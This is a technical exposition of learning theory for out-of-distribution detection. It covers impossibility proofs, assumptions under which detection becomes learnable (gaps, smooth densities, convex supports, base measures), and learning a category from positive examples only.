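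3. Let the ID source produce the points that this pattern accepts, and the OOD source those that it flags. No rule in H separates the two groups, so the lowest risk at α = 1/2 is above zero. The rule from step 1 makes no ID errors.
4. If some rule flags all the OOD points, both ends of the curve are at zero and the linear condition fails, as with the intervals.
5. If no rule flags all of them, consider OOD sources that each produce just one of the points. By the first condition, some rule flags each point, so the learner has to flag it whenever it is the OOD input. It cannot tell which point that will be, so it would have to flag them all, and no rule does.

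Finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary PAC learning, but here it is one of the conditions for failure. Networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension, and Fang and colleagues show that standard network classes also satisfy the first condition if they are large enough. The theorem therefore covers ordinary neural networks when there are infinitely many possible inputs, but not a learner whose set of rules is unlimited.

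### Ranking inputs instead of flagging them

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to learners that only rank inputs, leaving someone else to choose the threshold. Ranking quality is measured by the AUROC. The learner picks a ranking from a given class, and its expected AUROC must approach the best in the class for every pair of sources.

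Since α no longer matters, the proof mixes two OOD sources instead of mixing ID with OOD. For a fixed ranking, the AUROC against a mixture of OOD sources is the weighted average of the AUROCs against each source. The learner sees the same ID data whichever OOD source comes later, so its expected AUROC must average in the same way. If the learner succeeds, the best achievable AUROC must do so too.

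The AUROC is not learnable over all pairs of ID and OOD sources if the class contains two rankings that put some pair of inputs, a and b, in opposite orders. Suppose the ID source produces a and b with equal probability, one OOD source always produces a, and another always produces b. Ranking a as less familiar gives an AUROC of 0.75 against the source of a's and 0.25 against the source of b's. The opposite ranking swaps these numbers, and a tie gives 0.5 against both. The two AUROCs always add up to 1, and a learner trained only on ID examples has no information about which OOD source it will face, so it falls at least 0.25 short of the best ranking against one of them.

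The AUROC is also not learnable for disjoint supports if three conditions hold. For every input, some ranking in the class must put that input alone in last place, as the least familiar. The comparisons the rankings make between inputs must have a finite VC dimension d. There must also be at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs, which for d = 10 is about 1,470, far fewer than the number of possible small photographs. The other results for AUROC are weaker than those for risk. The averaging condition is necessary for learning, but Fang and colleagues do not prove that it is sufficient, even in the simplest domain spaces.

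### Disjoint supports with every rule allowed

The theorem about disjoint supports does not rule out learning with a richer set of rules or with more data, collected until the learner has enough. Garov and Chaudhuri show that even both together are not enough for inputs described by real numbers. They allow every possible rule, so a perfect one always exists. They also give the learner α and let it draw any number of samples, as long as it stops with probability 1. Detection over all pairs with disjoint supports is still not learnable, even non-uniformly. For any learner, there is a pair on which its expected risk is at least α(1 − α).

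Their proof hides the OOD input in a gap that is too small for the learner to notice:

1. Train the learner on an ID source that is uniform between 0 and 1. Since it stops eventually, there is a number M such that it almost always stops within M samples.
2. Now cut a tiny gap around some point y out of the interval and move the gap's probability, ε, to the distant point 3. This gives a new ID source. Let the OOD source always produce y, so that the supports are disjoint.
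3. M samples from the uniform source all miss the gap with probability at least 1 − Mε. With a small enough gap, the learner therefore almost always sees the same data, and outputs the same rule, as it would without the gap.
4. Suppose the learner's expected risk is at most λ on every pair. Then it accepts y with probability at most about λ/α, since otherwise it would miss too many OOD inputs. This holds for every y, so on the original uniform source it accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval on average.
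5. It therefore flags at least a share 1 − λ/α of the uniform source's inputs, all of which are false alarms. Hence λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which simplifies to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

With α = 1/2 this bound is 1/4, whereas tossing a coin gives a risk of 1/2. The same construction yields a stronger bound if we count both misses and false alarms on the source with the gap. Suppose the learner accepts a share a of the interval on average. Then it accepts some point y with probability at least a. With the gap around that y, its risk is at least αa + (1 − α)(1 − a), apart from an error that vanishes as the gap shrinks. This expression is never below the smaller of α and 1 − α. A detector that flags everything or accepts everything can achieve that risk without any training data, so in the worst case the data do not help.

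Extra samples do not help because the learner has to stop at some point when the source really is uniform. Whatever its stopping rule, some gap is too small for it to have found by then. With a million samples, a gap with a ten-millionth of the probability goes unnoticed at least 90% of the time. Labelled OOD examples would remove the difficulty, because if half of the training set came from the OOD source, about half of the training set would be y.

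### A conjecture about simple rules

Fang and colleagues had conjectured that, when H is learnable in the ordinary agnostic sense, detection is learnable exactly when H meets a compatibility condition. The condition requires that, for each ID source and each tolerance, a single rule in H is nearly best both on ID inputs and against every OOD source that can accompany that ID source. Garov and Chaudhuri refute this conjecture using gaps like those above and a class of rules that each accept every point of the interval except one. The class has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it can flag two points of the interval.

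Their counterexample needs two small repairs. They check the condition for one pair of sources at a time, but the OOD point can lie anywhere in the gap. Several OOD sources therefore share an ID source, and no single rule in the class flags the points from all of them. Their rules also flag the point 3, which the ID source can produce. Both problems disappear if every rule also accepts 3 and the OOD point is always the midpoint of the gap. Each ID source then has only one OOD source, and some rule makes no errors on the pair. A learner with a fixed number of samples still cannot find a small enough gap, so the conjecture is false.

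Such a simple class fails only when the learner has no OOD examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, likewise find that finite VC dimension is not enough when a learner sees only members of a category and must choose its rule from the given class.

### A No Free Lunch theorem

A No Free Lunch theorem in ordinary learning theory shows that no learner does well on every problem when the possible labellings are too varied. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a counterpart for detection. They measure variety with a VC dimension defined on the domain space. A domain space shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, it contains a pair of sources whose ID support includes exactly one group and whose OOD support includes exactly the other. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

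The theorem is that detection is not uniformly learnable if this dimension is infinite and the domain space is closed under mass-shifting. Closure means that if the space contains a pair of sources, it also contains every pair with the same two supports, however the probability is spread within them.

Suppose the learner draws N samples. Take 3N points that the domain space shatters, make a random 2N of them ID and the other N OOD, and give the points in each group equal probability. After N samples, at least half of the ID points remain unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the OOD points. Accepting all unseen points gives a risk of α, and flagging them all gives a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. The expected risk is therefore at least the smaller of these two numbers. A larger N does not lower this bound, because the number of points grows with N.

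The closure condition lets the sources concentrate on the chosen points. If the domain space forced the probability of such points to shrink quickly along some known list, mistakes on all but the first few would hardly matter. Smooth densities are also not closed under mass-shifting, because they cannot concentrate on single points. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore also prove a version that uses small regions in place of points.

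Suppose an environment has a million states, a random half of which are ID. The ID source produces its 500,000 states with equal probability, and the OOD source does the same with the others. A learner draws 1,000 samples from the ID source and is then tested on an equal mixture of the two sources. It can safely accept the thousand or so states it has seen. Slightly more than half of the remaining 999,000 are OOD, so the best it can do is flag them all, which gives an error rate of 49.9%. To bring this down to 5%, it would need about 1.15 million samples, more than the number of states.

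This detector never misses an OOD state, but its false alarm rate is 99.8%, so an agent that stopped at every flag would almost never get anything done.

The No Free Lunch theorem, unlike the results for simple classes, is not specific to OOD detection. A learner with 1,000 labelled examples of both kinds would do hardly any better on a random division of a million states. However, a small VC dimension is enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but not OOD detection. In one of Garov and Chaudhuri's examples, the ID source never produces one of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It produces the others with equal probability, and occasionally a number above n. The OOD source always produces the missing number. The class of possible ID supports has VC dimension 1, as does the class of possible OOD supports. But if a learner has fewer than n/2 samples, more than half of the numbers up to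 n do not appear in them, and any of those could be the missing one. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no fixed sample size is enough.

### Are the worst cases too contrived?

An engineer may object that no camera produces a uniform distribution with a microscopic hole in it, and Garov and Chaudhuri are somewhat sympathetic. Their definitions let an adversary choose the pair of sources after seeing how the learner works, which nobody does in a benchmark. They suggest that analyzing average risk might give more positive results.

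Averaging alone does not help, though, because the No Free Lunch proof already averages over random divisions of the points. In the example with a million states, the 49.9% is the lowest possible average over all divisions. The gap argument also works when the gap is in a random place. These results depend on the absence of any pattern connecting the inputs a learner has seen to those it has not, rather than on a few unusual pairs that a learner would be unlucky to meet.

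Real data do have such patterns. A photograph of a cat with one pixel changed is still a photograph of a cat, so each training example also gives information about similar inputs. Assumptions that express this can make detection learnable. Natural OOD inputs also usually spread over many possibilities instead of repeating a single point. The impossibility theorems therefore do not rule out a detector that works well on photographs. They show that every learner fails on some pair in a very large domain space, but do not estimate how often such pairs occur in practice. They also do not apply to a developer who has OOD examples to train on.

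The objection is weaker when an opponent chooses the inputs. Self-play may never produce some reachable positions that look almost the same as ones it does produce. An opponent can return to such a position in every game, much as the OOD source in the proof always produces y. The theorems do not prove that Go or any other game contains such positions. But a guarantee for the agent would have to rule them out, and a sample of self-play games cannot do that without a further assumption about how unseen positions relate to seen ones.

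## Proofs of which assumptions about the data make detection learnable

Every positive theorem adds an assumption that rules out the hidden gaps and unseen points used in the impossibility proofs. Some assumptions concern the ID source, which the learner can sample, and others concern the OOD source, which it cannot. Nearly all of the theorems also require the two sources to have disjoint supports, so that a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri show that when a perfect rule exists, knowing α, the OOD share of the test inputs, does not affect whether detection is learnable. This is because the total risk can be close to zero only if the false alarm rate and the miss rate are both close to zero.

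### Finitely many inputs

Suppose there are only N possible inputs. A learner can accept the inputs it has seen in training and flag all others. With disjoint supports it never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms are the ID inputs it has not yet seen. Fang and colleagues bound their total probability as follows:

1. An input with ID probability p is absent from n samples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np).
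2. It therefore adds at most p·e^(−np) to the expected false alarm rate.
3. This amount is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718.
4. The expected false alarm rate is therefore at most N/(en).

The bound is the same for every in-distribution (ID) source, so the learning is uniform. With a million possible inputs, about 37 million samples guarantee an expected false alarm rate of at most 1%.

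The learner must be able to output the rule that accepts exactly the inputs it has seen, so the hypothesis class has to be very rich. Fang and colleagues prove how rich for a single ID class, assuming that the hypothesis class contains a rule that accepts everything and, for every input, a rule that flags it. Detection is then learnable over all pairs of ID and OOD distributions with disjoint supports if and only if the hypothesis class contains every possible accept-or-flag rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. If any other rule were missing, there would be a disjoint pair that no rule in the class could separate, as in the proof for limited sets of rules. This requirement contrasts with ordinary learning theory, where small classes are preferable. With N possible inputs there are 2^N rules, so a network that can represent nearly all of them needs at least N bits of storage.

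With several ID classes, a learner can combine such a detector with an ordinary classifier, as long as the loss for flagging an ID input is at least as large as the loss for giving it a wrong class label. Fang and colleagues also show that large enough neural networks meet the requirement on the hypothesis class. For networks, detection over all disjoint pairs is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. In their 2024 extension, they prove a similar result for rankings. With finitely many inputs, the AUROC is learnable if and only if, for every disjoint pair, some ranking in the class separates the two sources perfectly.

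The theorem technically covers every input to a digital computer, because these inputs come from a finite set. But there are about 10^7398 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour, and a guarantee that needs a comparable number of training examples is of no practical use. The number of possible positions on a Go board is also too large for such a guarantee to be useful.

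### Finitely many candidate sources

A learner needs far less data if it has a short list of possible ID sources. Suppose a factory uses one of five sensors, and the designer knows the exact distribution of readings from each. The learner only has to work out which sensor the factory uses and then output the rule the designer prepared for it.

Fang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many ID sources and a bounded input space, detection is learnable exactly when the compatibility condition from their conjecture holds. Their learner needs only one prepared rule per ID source. It compares the sample with each source and outputs the rule for the closest one. Its excess risk shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n. Any two sources on a finite list differ by at least some fixed amount, which a large enough sample reveals, so the gap argument does not apply.

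They consider this case realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets. But a dataset is a sample from an unknown source, and infinitely many sources could have produced it, including some with tiny gaps in their support. The theorem assumes a list that contains the true source. It also relies on the compatibility condition to specify what the OOD inputs are like, since the designer has to know the possible OOD sources to prepare a rule for each sensor.

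### Artificial outliers from a base measure

The gap argument uses an OOD source that puts all its probability on one point. Fang and colleagues exclude such sources by limiting density. They assume a known base measure μ, here a probability distribution over the input space, such as the uniform distribution on a cube. The density of an equal mixture of the ID and OOD sources, relative to μ, must lie between 1/b and b for some fixed number b, wherever μ can produce inputs. They also assume that the hypothesis class contains a perfect rule for every pair of ID and OOD sources and has a finite Natarajan dimension, which generalises the VC dimension to more than two labels.

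The learner considers all rules that make no errors on the ID sample. From these it picks the one that flags the most points drawn from μ. Points from μ thus stand in for outliers, although some of them fall in the ID region. The following version of the argument, for a single ID class, shows why this does no harm:

1. A perfect rule exists, so the two sources occupy separate regions. In each region, the density of the mixture is half that of the source there. The ID density is therefore at least 2/b in its region, and the OOD density at most 2b in its own.
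2. Let η be the false alarm rate of the chosen rule. Since the rule fits the ID sample, η is small for large samples by ordinary VC theory. The part of the ID region that the rule wrongly flags has a share of at most bη/2 of μ.
3. The perfect rule also fits the ID sample, and it flags the whole OOD region. The chosen rule flags at least as much of μ, apart from sampling error. The part of the OOD region that it accepts is therefore no larger than the part of the ID region that it wrongly flags, so its share of μ is also at most bη/2.
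4. The OOD density is at most 2b, so this part contains at most 2b × bη/2 = b²η of the OOD probability.

The miss rate is therefore at most b² times the false alarm rate. With b = 2, a false alarm rate of 1% guarantees a miss rate of at most 4%. With b = 10, the false alarm rate has to fall to 0.05% to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, had already given a theoretical justification for engineers' heuristic of using artificial outliers. They call an input x anomalous if h(x), the density of real inputs relative to a known distribution μ, is at most some threshold ρ. If real inputs are labeled +1 and inputs drawn from μ are labeled −1, with total weights 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ), the best possible classifier accepts x exactly when h(x) > ρ. They prove that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest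 possible error if and only if the regions the classifiers accept approach the set where h(x) > ρ, with the difference measured by μ. Engineers can therefore compare anomaly detectors on test data without any real anomalies.

Steinwart and colleagues stress that μ and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly. The sensor from the example about coordinates has 90% of its readings in the lower half of its range. With ρ = 1 and a uniform μ, the detector flags the upper half. If μ instead puts 95% of its probability in the lower half, h is about 0.95 there and 2 in the upper half, so the detector flags the common readings. Their measure of success also ignores any set that has probability zero under μ. A continuous μ gives every single point probability zero, so the theorem does not cover an OOD source that repeats one input.

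Fang and colleagues' density condition excludes such a source because it requires the OOD source to cover at least 1/(2b) of μ, or 5% when b = 10. The ID source must do the same, and together the two must cover everything μ can produce. Recognisable photographs are a tiny fraction of all pixel arrays, so b would be enormous if the base measure μ were uniform noise. A broad collection of photographs might make a better base measure, since both methods only need samples from μ.

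Fang and colleagues prove that, for neural networks and a single ID class, under mild technical conditions, detection is learnable in a density-based space if and only if the hypothesis class contains a perfect rule for every pair. For rankings, they show only that a perfect ranking is sufficient.

### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

Garov and Chaudhuri use one general procedure for assumptions about supports, called the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It considers every pair of ID and OOD sources in the domain space whose ID support contains the whole sample, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD support of every such pair. The true pair is always among those considered, so the procedure never misses an OOD input. Its only errors are false alarms, and the question is whether these disappear as the sample grows.

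The answer depends on how much the domain space allows the procedure to infer from each example:

- **Disjoint supports only.** Any input not in the sample could be OOD, so the procedure accepts just the sample itself. That works for a finite input space. For an ID source with a continuous density, it gives a false alarm rate of 100% at every sample size.
- **A known gap τ.** If every ID point is more than a distance τ from every OOD point, nothing within τ of an example can be OOD. The procedure accepts the union of balls of radius τ around the examples.
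- **A convex ID support.** A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The support must then contain the convex hull of the sample, which is the smallest convex set around it, and the procedure accepts this hull.

### A gap between the supports

The learner that accepts the union of balls is a nearest-neighbour detector, because it accepts an input if the closest training example is at most τ away. Fang and colleagues also point out that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds when there is a gap and the input space is compact, which for ordinary numerical inputs means closed and bounded. Garov and Chaudhuri need only a limit on the diameter of the ID support for detection to be uniformly learnable.

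The cost follows from the same calculation as for finitely many inputs. Suppose all ID inputs lie in a cube with d dimensions and edges of length 1. Divide it into cells with sides of at most τ/√d, so that no two points in a cell are more than τ apart. One example in a cell is then enough for the learner to accept the whole cell. If there are N cells, the expected false alarm rate is at most N/(en), and the miss rate is zero. For τ = 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, this gives:

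| Dimensions | Cells along each edge | Cells in total | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 368 |
| 2 | 15 | 225 | 8,300 |
| 3 | 18 | 5,832 | 215,000 |
| 5 | 23 | 6.4 million | 240 million |
| 10 | 32 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 |

These figures are not in either paper. They are upper bounds for this one learner, which may need far fewer samples on a particular source. By Garov and Chaudhuri's argument, about 190,000 samples are enough in two dimensions to bound the actual false alarm rate, rather than its average, with 95% confidence.

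No learner can avoid the exponential growth. In a grid with ten points along each edge of the cube, neighbouring points are 1/9 apart, so every division of the points into ID and OOD respects the gap of 0.1. In ten dimensions the grid has 10^10 points. By the No Free Lunch argument, any learner with up to 3.3 billion samples then has an expected error rate of at least 25% on an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs, for some pair of sources. Widening the gap with the dimension reduces the number of cells, but the number still grows exponentially. If τ is 0.1 × √d, the cells have sides of 0.1 and there are 10^d of them.

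Structure in the ID data can help. Only cells that the ID source can reach matter, and they need not be cubes. If all ID inputs lie on a straight segment of length 1, ten pieces of length 0.1 cover it, so 368 samples suffice even in ten dimensions. The learner doesn't need to know about the segment, because it accepts the same balls either way. This may partly explain why distance-based detectors work on photographs, which vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow.

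Without a limit on the diameter, no fixed sample size is enough, because the ID source can spread over any number of points that lie far apart. Detection is still non-uniformly learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a learner that first estimates how far the data extend. To have at most 1% error with 95% confidence, it draws 738 examples and measures the distance from the first one to the farthest. With 97.5% confidence, a ball of that radius around the first example contains at least 99.5% of the ID probability. The learner then proceeds as if this ball contained the whole support, but the size of the ball and the number of further samples it requires can't be known in advance.

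Practical detectors usually measure distances between the internal features that a trained network computes from its inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri expect the features of ID and OOD data to be well separated if the network is suitably trained. But even when the inputs are far apart, their features may not be, because a network can compute the same features from two very different inputs.

### Smooth densities

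When the supports are disjoint but may be arbitrarily close, a limit on how fast a density changes can replace the assumption of a gap between them. A density f is Hölder continuous if, for some fixed positive C and γ, |f(x) − f(y)| is at most C·|x − y|^γ for all x and y. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection with disjoint supports is non-uniformly learnable if either the ID density or the OOD density satisfies this condition with known C and γ. It is uniformly learnable if the ID support also has a known maximum diameter.

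Suppose the OOD density is smooth. Because it is zero at every ID point, it must also be low nearby. The learner divides the space into small cells and accepts each cell that contains an example, so it misses OOD inputs only in cells where they are rare. For inputs between 0 and 1, with γ = 1 and C = 10, cells of width w give a miss rate of at most 10w. With a width of 0.001, the miss rate is at most 1%, and about 36,800 samples are enough to keep the expected false alarm rate to 1%.

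If instead the ID density is smooth, it is zero at every point outside the ID support and low around each such point. A cell of width w that contains any such point has an ID probability of at most Cw². The learner accepts only cells with clearly more examples than that probability would produce, so with high probability every accepted cell lies entirely inside the ID support. In the same one-dimensional example, Garov and Chaudhuri's formulas call for about 54 million samples for a false alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. In return, the detector has no misses, even against a source that repeats a single input.

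The smoothness of the OOD source is a stronger assumption than it may appear, because it prevents the source from lying entirely within a narrow gap. In one dimension with C = 10, a density that rises and falls at the maximum rate needs an interval of length 0.63 to reach a total probability of 1.

### Convex supports

If a source has a density, a new ID input falls outside the convex hull of n examples, causing a false alarm, exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1 points. Each of these points is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected false alarm rate is the expected number of corners divided by n + 1. On a line, a convex support is an interval, and the hull of the sample runs from the smallest example to the largest. This hull has two corners, so 199 examples give an expected false alarm rate of 1% for any source with a density.

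In two dimensions, the number of corners on the hull can grow as fast as the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri take an ID source that spreads nearly all its probability evenly over the circumference of a disc and puts the rest inside. The support is the whole disc, which is convex, but the hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the circumference only at its corners. Nearly every new input falls on the circumference between two corners, outside the hull, and is wrongly flagged as OOD, however many examples the learner has.

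Other learners have the same problem as the hull. If a thin cap is cut off the disc and the OOD source always produces one point on the removed arc, a learner with a limited sample will almost never detect that the cap is missing. The earlier gap argument then gives the same bound of α(1 − α) on the risk. Garov and Chaudhuri's version needs a small correction because it moves the cap's probability to a point outside the disc, which makes the new support non-convex. Moving the probability to the centre of the disc keeps the support convex and leaves the rest of the proof intact. Convexity and disjointness are therefore not enough even for non-uniform learning in two or more dimensions.

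Requiring the ID source to have a density removes this counterexample, because the boundary of a convex set has zero volume and so zero probability. Every half-plane that contains a given interior point then has positive ID probability. With enough samples, each of these half-planes contains an example, so the hull includes the point. The hull therefore eventually covers nearly all the ID probability, and detection is non-uniformly learnable. For ID data distributed uniformly over a disc, about 6,200 examples reduce the expected false alarm rate to 1%.

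No sample size works for every such source, because the ID source can spread its probability over an arbitrarily thin ring just inside the circumference. Garov and Chaudhuri prove the negative result with small discs around the corners of a regular polygon. A convex support can include any subset of these discs and exclude the rest, so the No Free Lunch argument applies again.

Convexity is also doubtful for many kinds of data. The average of two photographs of cats is a double exposure, which a detector based on the convex hull would accept. And in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the hull of up to 3,072 examples has zero volume, so the detector would flag every new input drawn from a distribution with a density.

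Garov and Chaudhuri also find some families of supports that are easy to learn. Suppose normal readings run from 0 up to an unknown limit, and readings above the limit are OOD. A learner that accepts everything up to the largest example needs ln(1/δ)/ε samples to reach error ε with confidence 1 − δ, or 300 samples for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. The possible supports are nested, so each example shows that all the readings below it are also normal.

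### Which assumptions can be checked, and which hold against an adversary

ID examples cannot confirm any assumption about where OOD inputs lie, including disjointness. They can refute some assumptions about the ID source. Two examples farther apart than the assumed maximum diameter refute that assumption, and too many examples in one small region refute an assumed smoothness constant. But ID examples alone can never refute convexity, because any sample is contained in some convex set. A known OOD example refutes convexity if it lies inside the convex hull of the ID examples, and refutes the assumed gap if it lies within τ of an ID example.

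An adversary who repeats one input that the finished detector accepts violates the limits on how concentrated the OOD source can be. Raising b to allow such a source does not make the theorem about base measures useful. With a million equally weighted states, a source that repeats one of them requires b to be at least 500,000, which makes the bound b²η far greater than 1 for any realistic η.

Assumptions about supports can still work against an adversary. Under the gap assumption, the ball learner accepts no OOD inputs, so an adversary who has to respect the gap cannot fool it. But an opponent in a game does not have to respect the gap. A game starts from a familiar position, so the first position outside the self-play support is always one move away from a position inside it. If τ is smaller than the effect of one move, each ball contains only its own example and the learner merely memorises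 positions. If τ is larger, the gap assumption is false. It might still be useful to assume only that a gap separates familiar positions from those in which the agent is about to blunder, since the detector would then have several moves in which to give a warning.

The table lists the assumptions, each combined with disjoint supports. The last column applies only to inputs outside the ID support, because all of these detectors are meant to accept inputs inside it.

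| Assumption | Learnability | Can ID data check it? | Does it survive an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many inputs, nearly every rule available | Uniform | Not needed: the input format settles it | Yes |
| Finitely many known ID sources, with compatibility | Uniform | Data can refute the list, but not check compatibility | Only if the prepared rules allow for single repeated inputs |
| Mixture density between 1/b and b, with a perfect rule in a class of finite dimension | Uniform | No, because the limit also covers the OOD source | No |
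| Gap τ | Non-uniform | No | Yes, if the adversary cannot enter the gap |
| Gap τ and bounded diameter | Uniform | Data can refute only the diameter | Yes, if the adversary cannot enter the gap |
| Smooth OOD density | Non-uniform, or uniform with bounded diameter | No | No |
| Smooth ID density | Non-uniform, or uniform with bounded diameter | Data can refute it, but not confirm it | Yes |
| Convex ID support | Uniform on a line, not learnable in more dimensions | No | Yes on a line |
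| Convex ID support and an ID density | Non-uniform in two or more dimensions | Repeated examples refute the density, but nothing refutes convexity | Yes |

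## Proofs about learning a category from its members only

Convexity and nested ranges are assumptions about the shape of the familiar region. A branch of learning theory older than OOD detection covers the general question of which collections of candidate shapes let a learner find the right one from examples of its members.

Leslie Valiant, whose 1984 work founded PAC theory, remarked that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but may prefer not to do so for non-elephants. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) notes that his original model differs from what is now called PAC learning. In the original, the learner saw only members of a category, could ask whether any input it chose was a member, and had to return a rule that accepted no non-members. Ben-David and colleagues study a version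 in which the learner cannot ask questions but its rule may accept a few non-members. They trace this version to a 1987 paper by Natarajan.

In this version, the category is a set L from a class of sets H. Test inputs come from an unknown source that can produce both members of L and outsiders. The learner receives n independent examples, all members of L, and outputs a set of inputs to accept. Its error is the probability that it accepts an outsider or flags a member. As in PAC learning, a sample size that depends only on H, ε and δ must be enough for every L in H and every source.

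Learning a category from its members only is OOD detection with a single ID class. The ID source produces members, the OOD source produces outsiders, and the domain space contains every pair of sources that some set in H separates. Accepting an outsider is a miss in OOD detection, but papers on this model call it a false positive.

### The version space and the closure

After seeing a sample S, the learner can rule out every set that leaves out an example. The sets that remain form the version space, V(S) = {h in H : S ⊆ h}. The closure of S is the intersection of the sets in V(S). For the readings with an unknown upper limit, the closure runs from 0 to the largest example.

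A learner that outputs the closure never accepts an outsider, because the true category L is always in the version space and so the closure lies inside L. Garov and Chaudhuri's Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure never accepts one for the same reason. The learner's only errors are false alarms. The closure is the largest region guaranteed to contain no outsiders, because every input outside it is excluded by at least one consistent hypothesis.

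### The intersection condition

Let H∩ be the class of all finite intersections of sets in H. A learner that may output any set can succeed, making the false alarms disappear, if and only if H∩ has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this theorem to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus.

Finite dimension is enough because, on any finite collection of points, a closure agrees with some set in H∩. The closures therefore also have finite VC dimension, and ordinary PAC theory applies to them. A closure contains every example in the sample, so with enough examples it probably contains nearly everything the ID source produces.

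Upright rectangles in the plane satisfy the condition. Two overlapping rectangles intersect in another rectangle, so taking intersections adds nothing new except the empty set, and the VC dimension stays at 4. The closure is the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the examples. Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, bounds its error as follows, for a source with a continuous density:

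1. Along each side of the true rectangle, mark off an inner strip with ID probability ε/4.
2. If every strip contains an example, the box reaches into all four strips. It then leaves out only parts of the strips, so its false alarm rate is at most ε.
3. By the calculation used for finite classes, all m examples miss a given strip with probability at most e^(−εm/4).
4. The probability that any strip is empty is therefore at most 4e^(−εm/4), and this is at most δ once m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

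For ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives 351 examples. The same argument in d dimensions uses 2d strips and needs (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ) examples. For a small colour picture, which has 3,072 numbers, this is about 1.44 million examples, whereas the ball learner's bound grew exponentially with the dimension. However, the smaller bound depends on a much stronger assumption. If normal readings form two separate clusters, the bounding box also accepts everything between them.

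Half-planes fail the condition. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line, and half-planes have VC dimension 3, so they are easy to learn from examples of both kinds. Given 1,001 points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Suppose the OOD source always produces the same one of these points, and the ID source produces the other 1,000 with equal probability. After 500 ID examples, at least 500 ID points remain unseen, and the learner cannot tell them from the OOD point. If the learner accepts a share s of the unseen points, its miss rate, averaged over the possible choices of OOD point, is s, and its false alarm rate is at least (1 − s)/2. Its error on an equal mixture of the two sources is then at least s/2 + (1 − s)/4, which is at least 25%. Because a circle can hold any number of points, the same argument applies to larger samples, so no sample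 size is enough for every source.

The general proof that the condition is necessary shows that any class violating it has points that behave like those on the circle. Suppose the sets in H∩ can label k points in every possible way. Then for each point, some intersection contains all the others but excludes that one. At least one of the intersected sets must exclude the point, and that set contains all the others. H therefore contains k sets that each exclude a different point, as the half-planes do. The rules that accept everything except one point, which learners failed to learn in the earlier counterexample, also have this structure.

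In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) note that the condition remains necessary even if members are guaranteed to make up some fixed share of the test inputs. In the circle example, members already make up half of them. Restricting the source helps more. According to Ben-David and colleagues, the same three researchers have methods that learn every class of finite VC dimension when the source satisfies a mild smoothness condition.

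Hanneke and colleagues prove that half-planes also become learnable if the learner can query whether inputs of its choice are members, as in Valiant's original model. For each corner of the convex hull of the examples, the learner extends the two adjoining edges and closes them off with a third line, which makes a triangle around the whole hull. At the corner nearest the true boundary, this triangle can be drawn so that it lies entirely inside the half-plane. Since that corner is unknown, the learner queries the three corners of each triangle in turn. If all three are members, so is everything inside the triangle, and the learner outputs it. Triangles have small VC dimension, so few familiar inputs fall outside.

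The method depends on the learner being able to ask about any point in the plane. When the only possible inputs are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, a half-space can cut off any one of the 2^d corners. Hanneke and colleagues show that no learner can succeed in this setting with a number of examples and questions polynomial in d.

### Learners that must choose from the class

A proper learner must output a set that belongs to H. This restriction does not change which classes are learnable in ordinary PAC learning, but it does when the learner sees only members. Suppose the candidate sets are {0, 1} and {0, 2}, and every example is 0. An unrestricted learner can output {0}, but a proper learner must also accept 1 or 2, and the one it accepts may not belong to the category.

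Fang and colleagues' definition also requires the learner to choose from a fixed hypothesis space. An engineer who fits a detector of fixed form is similarly limited to the detectors that form can express.

A proper learner that must never accept an outsider can succeed only if H contains every non-empty intersection of its sets. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) proves this when the set of possible inputs is finite. Suppose f and g are in H but their intersection is not, and every example comes from the intersection. The category could be f or g, so the output must lie inside both. If the error tolerance is small enough, the output must also contain every point of the intersection. The output must then equal the intersection, which a proper learner cannot output because it is not in H.

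Natarajan conjectured that the requirement still holds when the learner may accept a few outsiders. Ben-David and colleagues refute this and give the exact condition. A class is properly learnable from members only, by a learner that may use randomness, if and only if it has finite VC dimension and satisfies *uniform exterior separability*. For every η > 0 there must be a number M such that, for every finite non-empty sample S that fits some set in H, the version space V(S) contains a list h₁, …, h_M with

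|{j : x ∈ h_j}| ≤ ηM for every x outside the closure of S.

In words, the learner can list sets consistent with the sample so that any input the sample does not force it to accept belongs to only a small fraction of them. The list may repeat sets, and its length may depend on η but not on the sample.

One example is the class of all pairs {1, a}, where a is any whole number above 1. If the learner has seen only 1s, the closure is {1}, which is not in the class. The learner can instead pick one of the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3}, …, {1, 1001} at random. It then accepts any OOD input fixed beforehand with probability at most 1/1,000. A learner without randomness fails because it returns the same pair, say {1, 7}, every time the ID source produces only 1s. It then never flags an OOD source that always produces 7.

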